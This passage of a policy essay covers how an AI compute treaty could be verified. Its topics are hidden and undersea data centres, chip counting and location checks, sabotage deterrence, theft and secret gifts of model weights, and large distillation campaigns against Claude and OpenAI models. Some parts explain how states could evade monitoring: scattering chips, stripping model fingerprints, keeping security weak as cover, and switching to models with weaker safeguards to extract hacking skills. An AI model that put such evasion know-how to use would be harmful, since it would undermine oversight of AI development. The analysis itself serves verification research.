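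The more serious problem is that the test did not involve concealment. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that analysts can mostly detect sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owner doesn't try to hide them. If the owner does try, they say nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. This range is their judgement, and they acknowledge that the 10,000 figure depends on a single analysis. Intelligence services may do better than public researchers. A government could test this by disguising a few of its own sites and asking analysts to find them, much as American auditors tested border crossings with radioactive sources.

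### Counting chips

Inspectors can also start from the number of chips that factories have made and subtract the ones they can account for. Using public sources, Epoch AI has located the data centres that house about 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It has traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown.

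Koopmanschap and Barten think that further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden site. That limit isn't very reassuring, because a million chips could fill ten sites of 100,000 chips each. Investigators may also know who owns chips without knowing where they are, as in the dispute over Megaspeed's missing 50,000 chips. The wide range of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate adds to the uncertainty.

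Data centres can escape notice even when nobody is hiding them. Epoch AI looks for new ones in news reports, rumours and existing databases, but said that some would be too obscure to appear in any of these, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI also warned that many sites below 100 MW could add up to significant capacity.

Accounting errors also matter more as the world's stock of chips grows. A 1% error is about 200,000 chips in a stock of 20.2 million, and would be two million in a stock of 200 million. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem at large plutonium plants.

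### People who know

A hidden data centre needs builders, technicians and researchers, any of whom may reveal it. If 200 people know about a site and each has a 0.1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 18% in one year and 86% over ten.

This calculation assumes that people decide independently and have someone safe to tell. If each employee of the Soviet biological weapons programme had even that small chance of exposing it, the programme would probably not have stayed secret for so long. A state can choose loyal staff, watch them and stop them from travelling, and smaller sites need fewer people.

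MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* recommends that a treaty offer incentives and protection to researchers who report secret work. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American group that favours an international halt to advanced AI development.) Governments could set up rewards without any new technology. It would be harder to protect an informant who lives in a closed country and whose family would stay behind.

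### Data centres under the sea

A state might also put its chips where satellites can't see them. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could secretly train a large model using 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed.

Companies have sunk data centres, but only small ones. Microsoft kept a steel capsule with 864 servers off the Orkney islands from 2018 to 2020. The servers failed at about an eighth of the rate of servers on land, but Microsoft ended the project in 2024. The capsule drew 0.24 MW, whereas 100,000 H100s with their servers and network need 150 to 200 MW. Teague and colleagues assume capsules of 2 MW each, larger than any confirmed to have run fully underwater. A state would need 75 to 100 of them to power that many H100s, spread over roughly 2 to 9 hectares.

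Submarine cables could carry the power and the sea would provide the cooling. Repairs are a much bigger obstacle. When Meta trained a version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop every half hour. Many faults need only a restart, but others require someone to unplug a connector or clean an optical fibre, which nobody can do in a sealed capsule. The state could install many spare chips and connections, at great expense and with long delays.

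Once the site was running, a satellite would probably not notice its heat. Teague and colleagues estimate the rise in water temperature as

heat / (4 million × current speed × width of the site × depth of mixing),

with heat in watts and the other quantities in metres and seconds. If a site 100 metres wide releases 200 MW into the top 10 metres of water, a current of 0.17 metres per second keeps the rise to 0.3°C, within the normal variation of the sea surface. Coastal currents are usually faster than that. In a calm lake, the rise could be between 0.7 and 2.4°C, so an operator would have to avoid sheltered water.

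The site's transformers would also hum at a steady 100 or 120 hertz. Underwater microphones could probably pick up the hum from 5 to 20 kilometres away, so they would usually have to be inside the host's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumps make the same tone. The estimate of the hum's loudness could also be off by up to 15 decibels either way, or about a factor of 30 in sound power.

Monitors would have their best chance of detecting an undersea data centre while the state was building it. About 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay power cables. Few shipyards can make suitable pressure hulls. Satellites can track the ships and observe the yards. A state that finished building before the treaty took effect would avoid detection at this stage, but repair ships might still reveal the site later.

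Teague and colleagues conclude that a mine or a disguised factory would be a more attractive hiding place, because lorries can deliver equipment and technicians can walk in. Their study consists of engineering estimates that nobody has tested by hiding a site and looking for it. But its comparison with land sites doesn't depend on the exact figures, because it is based mostly on repairs being much easier on land.

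### A model of a secret project

How much a hidden data centre matters depends on what its owner could do with it before others discover it. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called Plan A that includes a model of this. In the scenario, the United States and China take joint control of new chips, trace existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can inspect.

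*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by scenario contributor Scott Alexander, reports the group's estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Public researchers have traced only 78% of them to an owner, so the estimate depends heavily on access to sales records that companies now keep private. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an account of an interview with Kokotajlo, similarly puts about 99% of capacity in large sites that states could declare.

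The group has given several estimates of how much computing capacity would stay hidden. It estimates that a well-run Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States clear proof. Its median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later discovery. One branch of the scenario gives the secret project only about 500,000 out of some 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029, or 0.25%, which is a sixth of the share that Alexander mentions. The group was still revising its supplements in late September, according to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026).

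The group expects the secret project to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Some readers found this hard to believe, because in a version of the scenario without a deal, companies finish the same work in about a year. The group replied that computing capacity is a key driver of progress. Open projects would use about half of the 200 million H100-equivalents for research, which is 200 times what the secret project has.

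It is much less clear how much such a shortage would slow a project. Suppose the open projects would need one year, and a project with R times fewer chips needs R^a years. Progress is proportional to the number of chips if a is 1, and doesn't depend on it if a is 0. This calculation is much simpler than the group's model, but it shows which assumptions matter most.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | a = 0.3 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.7 |
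|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 5 years | 14 years | 41 years |
| 1.5 million | 3.5 years | 8 years | 19 years |
| 3 million | 3 years | 6 years | 12 years |

The length of the project depends more on *a* than on the number of hidden chips. With 500,000 chips, lowering *a* from 0.7 to 0.3 shortens the project from 41 years to five. Increasing the number of chips sixfold at *a* = 0.5 shortens it from 14 years to six. Researchers haven't measured *a* for this kind of work, and it could change if AI systems take over most of the research.

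The risk of discovery also depends on how long the project takes. With a 10% chance of discovery each year, a five-year project has a 59% chance of staying secret, and a 14-year project has a 23% chance. Observers would therefore probably find a project as slow as the group expects, but they would have much less time to find it if the group is wrong about the speed. The branch in which the secret project continues assumes that nobody finds it after the initial diversion. The group thinks later discovery is very likely, especially once better lie detectors exist, but such detectors are speculative.

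Plan A would make AI research public, which could also speed up the secret project because its team could copy new methods without running the experiments itself. To limit this benefit, the plan would have the open projects improve their models mainly by using more chips, which the secret team can't copy. That requires governments to hold back software improvements, which are harder to monitor than chips.

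*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* ranks the collapse of the deal as a bigger risk than a secret project. This seems plausible if a secret project would take more than ten years, since many arms control agreements have not lasted that long. But a rival's fear of a secret project could make the deal collapse, so the two risks are not separate.

### Tracking new chips

Inspectors would have less to search for if no new chip went missing. A few companies control the most important stages of production. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think it is already technically feasible for inspectors to follow each chip from the factory through packaging to its data centre.

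Tracking chips has an advantage over searching for hidden sites because it works whatever the size of the site. An inspector with a record of every chip can notice a loss of 100 chips or 100,000, although 100 would be easier to steal. But no such international system exists, and it would not cover the millions of chips already sold.

A register would not stop a government from falsifying its own factory's output either. American officials estimated that the Chinese company Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. If China left a tenth of those chips out of its records, it would have 20,000 for a hidden site. To detect this, foreign inspectors would have to count chips inside the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten did not study how rivals could check each other's enforcement.

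Once installed, a chip could help prove where it is. A trusted computer sends the chip a random question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key stored inside it. Signals in an optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer comes back within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. An operator can delay the answer, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster.

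The method fails if someone extracts the key, because another device could then respond in the chip's place. It also gives only an approximate location. If the owner disconnects the chip, it can't respond, and monitors would know only that something may be wrong, not where the chip has gone.

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported advanced chips within six months of becoming law. It is an export control measure, so it would help the United States check foreign buyers but give other countries no way to check American data centres.

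### Checking what declared chips do

A state might not need a hidden data centre if an ally lets it use declared chips. Counting the chips would not reveal this, because they would all be in place, so inspectors also have to check what the chips are being used for.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals that include detailed work from 2025 by Baker and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart. Scher and Thiergart list up to a hundred possible measures. Baker and colleagues combine six layers of verification, ranging from security features inside the chips and separate monitoring devices to interviews and whistleblowers. Most of these layers would fail together for a hidden site, because a monitoring device attached to a declared chip can't detect a building full of undeclared ones. The six layers would therefore miss more than the one in 64 violations expected if each layer missed half and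 the layers were independent.

Inspectors could also ask an operator to keep records of its computing jobs, and then repeat a random sample of those jobs themselves. If 1% of the records are false, repeating 300 jobs gives the inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. They would need records exact enough to reproduce the original results, and a way to repeat the jobs without learning business or military secrets.

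Inspectors can already visit a site, install cameras and, as a last resort, confirm that the operator has switched the chips off. More automated methods would let lawful work continue with less intrusion, but they still need development. Alexander writes that the technology for Plan A would take one or two years to prepare. According to the account of Kokotajlo's interview, the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, plus 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. These estimates come from supporters of the plan, which no pair of rival governments has tried.

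Koopmanschap and Barten found that most proposals focus more on monitoring declared sites than on finding hidden ones. The Institute for Progress wants American intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring AI computing that don't need another government's consent. These methods could help verify compliance with a treaty and would also be useful without one.

The United States and China are still far from accepting mutual inspection. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments have since agreed to further dialogue on AI, but not to limits on chips or inspections of data centres. Inspections would expose many other secrets, as in the "dead zone" that Vaynman and Volpe describe.

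### Smaller needs and scattered chips

Detection will become harder if states can build dangerous systems with fewer chips. Four of the proposals would limit the total number of calculations in a training run, but their limits already range from 10^24 to 10^27. An H100 can perform about 10^15 calculations per second, and large training runs typically achieve around 40% of that. The table shows how long sites of different sizes would take to exceed each limit.

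| H100s | 10^24 limit | 10^25 limit | 10^27 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |

A site with 1,000 H100s looks like an ordinary commercial building from above, yet a state could use it to exceed the strictest limit in a month. To exceed the loosest limit in a reasonable time, a state would need a site large enough to notice. Searching for hidden buildings can therefore help enforce a loose limit much more than a strict one.

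A limit on chips would gradually become unenforceable as dangerous models need fewer of them. If such a model needs 100,000 chips today and better methods halve that number each year, it will need 10,000 in a little over three years and 1,000 in under seven. If the number falls by two thirds each year, it will reach those levels in about two and four years. *Introducing Plan A* acknowledges that an agreement between states that don't trust each other becomes impossible once university-scale equipment is enough. The plan's supporters want to use the time before then to make AI safe, and some others would restrict research to gain more time.

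A state could also scatter its chips and use distributed training, in which groups of chips in different places work on the same model and exchange results over a network. If 100,000 chips were spread over 1,000 containers, no single site would have distinctive cooling equipment. But the state would have 1,000 sites to keep secret. If each site had a 0.5% chance of exposure in a year, the chance that at least one would be exposed would be over 99%. If each site's chance were only 0.01%, the overall chance would be about 10%.

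MIRI argues that a state that scattered its chips would need technicians to visit tens of thousands of sites, and could not be certain that every technician would stay silent. It also proposes surprise inspections and an early count of existing chips, which would leave few to scatter. However, exposing one site might not reveal the others if the state kept its teams apart.

According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful distributed training run so far reached only about 0.1% of the scale of leading models, even with specialised AI chips. The essay also cites a Plan A estimate that someone using only ordinary devices would need 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers to train one leading model. No government could recruit that many devices secretly. But a state with hidden AI chips would not need them, so the estimate applies more to amateurs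 than to a well-funded cheat.

### Sabotage instead of a treaty

Some strategists think states could restrain each other without a treaty. Under a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each power would threaten to sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate AI, first through cyberattacks and then, if necessary, by striking its data centres. The threat is fairly credible against known sites. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes an attempted attack on one component that, if successful, would have shut a data centre for months.

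But Teague and colleagues point out that deterrence by sabotage also depends on locating a rival's computing capacity. If states already knew where declared sites were, sabotage could replace inspections there, but it would not help anyone find a hidden data centre.

The threat may also be too mild. If sabotage destroys only the hidden site, the cheat loses its investment and ends up roughly where it started. Iklé objected to purely restorative measures for this reason. If a government expects to gain ten times what the site cost, then by the earlier formula the threat deters it only if the chance of successful sabotage is above 91%. Threatening to destroy declared data centres as well would raise the loss, but also the risk of war.

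Misidentifying a site would also be dangerous. Israel bombed the Syrian reactor after photographs taken inside had identified it, but satellite images might not distinguish a small data centre from a hospital because both could have the same visible equipment. Plan A would include a more limited threat. Each side would hold switches that could disable the other's declared chips, or some new data centres would be located in third countries, where a rival could destroy them with less risk of war. Neither arrangement would cover undeclared chips.

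## Model weights and technical knowledge

A state needs a large hidden data centre mainly to train a model in secret. It can skip training if an ally trains the model at a declared site, perhaps with inspectors watching, and then sends over the finished weights.

### The size of the file

Suppose that the model has one trillion weights and that each takes up one byte. The file is one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. A line that carries one gigabit (10^9 bits) per second can send it in

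8 × 10^12 / 10^9 = 8,000 seconds,

or about 2.2 hours.

To run the model, the recipient has to fit all the weights into its chips' memory. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so 13 are enough. The recipient would probably use two eight-chip servers, which would leave some memory for the answers in progress. The table shows how the footprint grows with more ambitious uses. It assumes each chip draws one kilowatt, including cooling. It also assumes one copy can serve 500 people at once, which is a rough guess.

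| What the recipient does | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Runs one copy | 16 | 16 kW |
| Runs 100 copies | 1,600 | 1.6 MW |
| Serves a million people at once | 32,000 | 32 MW |
| Trains a successor with 10^27 calculations in ten months | 100,000 | 100 MW |

Satellite images are of little use for finding sites that draw less than about 10 MW, so analysts would probably miss the first two uses. Those uses might be enough for a spy agency that wants the model to search foreign software for flaws. A government that wants to offer the model to its whole population, or build a better one, needs a larger site, which others could find.

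Sending the file takes a single step, so in the earlier model only a penalty many times larger than the gain would deter it. That model's 5% chance of detection is probably too high here, since sending a terabyte of encrypted data over the internet is not unusual.

### Theft and gifts

The owner of a model usually wants to know if somebody copies it. The best-known guide to preventing theft comes from RAND (2024), an American research organisation. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and set out five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should stop.

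| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Logins that need more than a password |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Monitoring of every copy of the weights on the network |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
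| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated, guarded facilities for the most sensitive work |

RAND argues that the size of model weights makes theft easier to monitor or prevent. For example, if hardware limits the outgoing line to one megabit per second, a one-terabyte file takes 93 days to leave, compared with 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second. But AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) says copying the file would be trivial for anyone with unthrottled access. The highest security level, SL5, is still mostly a plan, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to write detailed requirements for it.

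Limits on transfer speed, alarms and logs do little against a government that wants to share a model, because it can order the company to lift the limits, switch off the alarms and delete the logs. RAND's analysis mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights, so it doesn't claim to cover this case. It does warn that companies will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services act against firms operating there.

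A gift of weights also leaves no gap in the supplier's stock for inspectors to find, as a gift of uranium might.

Good security could still help with attribution. If a poorly protected model turns up in another country, its owner can plausibly blame thieves, much as Pakistan blamed Khan. That excuse is less believable for a model protected at security level 5. A supplier planning a secret transfer therefore has a reason to keep its security weak, or at least to let others think it is.

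### Leaks and thefts on record

There is no public case of one government secretly giving another a large AI model. The documented cases are leaks and thefts. In March 2023, somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta started sharing them with selected researchers. In January 2024, an employee of a customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of Mistral's models. Users guessed its origin from its answers before Mistral's chief executive confirmed it. RAND counts at least one of these, and arguably both, as the irreversible leak of a leading model.

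Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, stole technical knowledge rather than model weights. From 2022 he copied hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a private account. Google found out in late 2023, when it noticed further uploads and learned that he had told investors in Beijing that he headed a start-up. A San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage in January 2026.

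Two of the people in these cases drew attention to themselves by publishing what they had taken, and the third by looking for investors. A state that stole weights would have no reason to do either. SecurityWeek notes that thieves can copy weights without altering the original file, so the owner may never know. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. So the short list of known thefts is weak evidence that few have happened.

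### Training on a rival's answers

A company can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends one model many questions and trains another on the answers. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. CNAS (2026) lists unauthorised distillation as one of three ways to catch up in AI, alongside industrial espionage and getting more chips.

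American companies say that Chinese rivals have done this on a huge scale. Just Security dates early signs to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI made similar complaints about DeepSeek in a letter to Congress that month.

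Most of the individual questions looked harmless. Anthropic detected the campaigns from patterns such as tens of thousands of similar prompts about one narrow skill arriving from hundreds of accounts. Some of DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent their requests at coordinated times. Anthropic attributed one campaign to Moonshot because details in the requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

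In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported further campaigns by seven companies. It gave counts for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
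| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Distillation is easy to detect compared with a gift. Even if a company had only a one-in-a-million chance of noticing each exchange, it would almost certainly notice at least one of 16 million exchanges if the chances were independent. They are not independent, because many requests pass through the same resellers, but the company has the full record on its own computers and strong reasons to study it.

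But detection did not stop the practice. All three companies that Anthropic accused in February appeared again in September. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reports that Anthropic told American lawmakers about 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's later count for May to July was five times as high, so either the campaign grew after the company found it or the first count missed most of it.

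Blocking worked somewhat better than exposure. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, because the safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu then switched to an older Claude model and one from another American company, whose safeguards it thought were weaker. Companies can also buy other people's conversations with a model. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) explains that such purchases are hard to stop because the conversations may come from legitimate accounts.

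*OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI publicly accused Moonshot on 30 September. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* gives the details. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw up to 16,000 requests that used one technique for exposing a model's hidden reasoning. It eventually found more than 15,000 users sending similar prompts and shut the campaign down by 28 July. OpenAI wasn't sure that all the users belonged to one group, but it linked a core group to Moonshot. The campaign began on 1 July and Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July, so the surge came too late to help train K3, although earlier requests might have helped.

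Almost all these figures come from companies that compete with the accused, and outsiders cannot check those companies' logs. American agencies have since supported the general claim. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six firms, five of which are also on Anthropic's list, and says the Chinese government was "likely" aware. But it also lists GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1, which came out early that year. The dates are consistent only if the agencies mean a later version of R1.

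China rejects the accusations and has threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to hold back Chinese AI. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes the Chinese analyst Tian Feng, who calls the claims an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later. How much these companies gained is also unclear. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how important distillation is to China's AI sector as a whole.

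Distillation without permission is a form of taking, so it isn't a covert transfer. But a government could willingly help an ally distill a model by handing over transcripts of exchanges with it. At 10 kilobytes each, 16 million exchanges take up 160 gigabytes, about a sixth the size of the weights in the earlier example. The victim's logs exposed the Chinese companies, but in a willing transfer the supplier would hold those logs.

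### Recognising a model afterwards

If the recipient lets others use the model, those users may recognise it. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test of whether two models' outputs are more similar than those of unrelated models. Suppose unrelated models produce the same next word 50% of the time, and the suspect model and its possible parent do so 55% of the time. With 100 prompts, chance typically shifts the result by about five percentage points, so the difference means little, but with 10,000 prompts the shift is only half a point and the difference is very convincing.

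Using more prompts can't remove every error. A recipient may retrain the model so heavily that it no longer behaves much like the original, and the test then misses the connection. Independently built models may also behave alike, perhaps because they learned from much the same text, and the test could then wrongly identify one as a copy of the other.

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier methods for giving no guaranteed limit on such errors. Its method lets the tester set a limit in advance and produces a list of likely relatives. With a 5% limit and 50 candidates, two of them true relatives, the list covered the true relatives 96% of the time and contained 2.1 names on average. This implies about one wrong name in every six tests, or a 0.3% chance of listing each unrelated model. Even at this low rate, an intelligence service that made 1,000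 comparisons between unrelated models would get about three false matches, so if there were also one real copy to find, only about one match in four would be right.

Both methods need the suspect model's answers. If a spy agency runs one copy on an isolated network, outsiders can't collect any answers unless an insider brings some out.

A correct match between two models doesn't prove a secret transfer, because theft and distillation can also make models similar. Comparing the weights would help to rule out distillation, since a model trained on another's outputs normally starts from its own random weights. Inspectors would need both sets of weights, and the supplier has no reason to provide its own. The recipient could also use the transferred model to train a new one with different weights.

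Owners can hide a fingerprint in a model, for example by training it to give an odd answer to a secret phrase. Mistral had put a watermark in the model that leaked. Fingerprints help against theft, but a government that secretly transfers a model can send a copy without one. Even if the copy kept the fingerprint, outsiders wouldn't know what to look for.

A sudden improvement in a country's AI might raise suspicion of a secret transfer, but it has too many possible causes to prove one. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was good enough to prompt accusations within days. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained it on OpenAI's answers. A foreign intelligence service that suspected a secret transfer would have less evidence than OpenAI, which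 could search its own logs.

The remaining way to detect a transfer is through people who know about it. Giving away a model involves far fewer people than hiding a data centre. If ten people know about the file, and each is as likely to talk as in the earlier data centre example, the secret has only about a 10% chance of coming out within ten years. If the recipient uses the model widely, more people will learn that it exists, though they may not know where it came from.

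### Know-how and the people who have it

A supplier can also share its methods, meaning the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A state whose methods are two years out of date therefore needs about 2^(24/8) = 8 times as many chips. By teaching it the newer methods, an ally could enable a hidden site with 1,000 chips to do work that would otherwise take 8,000. An adviser might therefore help the recipient more than a smuggled shipment of chips, and would also make its site harder to find.

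Technical knowledge is harder to contain than weights because it exists in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways it can leak. The experts they consulted thought that leaks through people, such as recruited insiders and careless talk, were highly feasible for attackers at every level. The main defence they describe is to divide the knowledge so that few people know all of it. Dividing it can slow the work, as in secret biological programmes, and would not restrain a government that chose to send its best engineers.

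As with weapons, written methods alone may not be enough, so the recipient may also want experienced engineers to visit. Foreign intelligence services could in principle watch for such visits, as they did with North Korean nuclear specialists in Syria. But AI researchers often change jobs and countries. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that nearly half of the top researchers are originally from China, so a trip there is weak evidence of a secret transfer. AI engineers can also give much of their advice by video call, which might be difficult for centrifuge repairs.

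Know-how is less useful to a recipient with few chips, because the recipient still has to train the model. Weights resemble enriched uranium in that they spare the recipient its most visible work, while methods are more like a set of drawings.

### How long the gift is worth having

A nuclear weapon design can stay useful for decades, but AI models go out of date much faster, and other developers soon release similar ones for anyone to download. Ruberry reports Anthropic's warning that GLM-5.3, an openly released model from Z.ai, rivals Claude Mythos in hacking ability. The warning came about six months after outside testers first evaluated an early version of Mythos, which Anthropic has not released to the general public. Anthropic wants tighter controls on Chinese companies, so it has a reason to stress the threat, and a model can match another in hacking without matching it in everything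 else. Still, a state that secretly received the Mythos weights might have gained a lead of only several months in hacking.

Such a short lead makes timely detection almost impossible. Outsiders needed about five years or more to confirm most of the secret nuclear transfers. Even if they confirmed a gift of weights within one year, the recipient would already have had most of the benefit.

A supplier is also less tempted to make a gift that provides only a short lead. If outsiders have a 5% chance of proving the gift and then a 20% chance of punishing it, the total chance of punishment is 1%. Because the supplier's government keeps whatever it gained, the penalty must be more than 100 times as large as the gain to deter it. Deterrence seems hopeless for a gift that decides a war, but less so for one that saves an ally six months of waiting, if the supplier could lose a major trading partner.

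If an arms control agreement stopped states from training more capable models and releasing them openly, nothing would overtake the best existing models, and a copy could stay valuable for many years. States would then be much more tempted to give copies away secretly, and the files would be no easier to detect.
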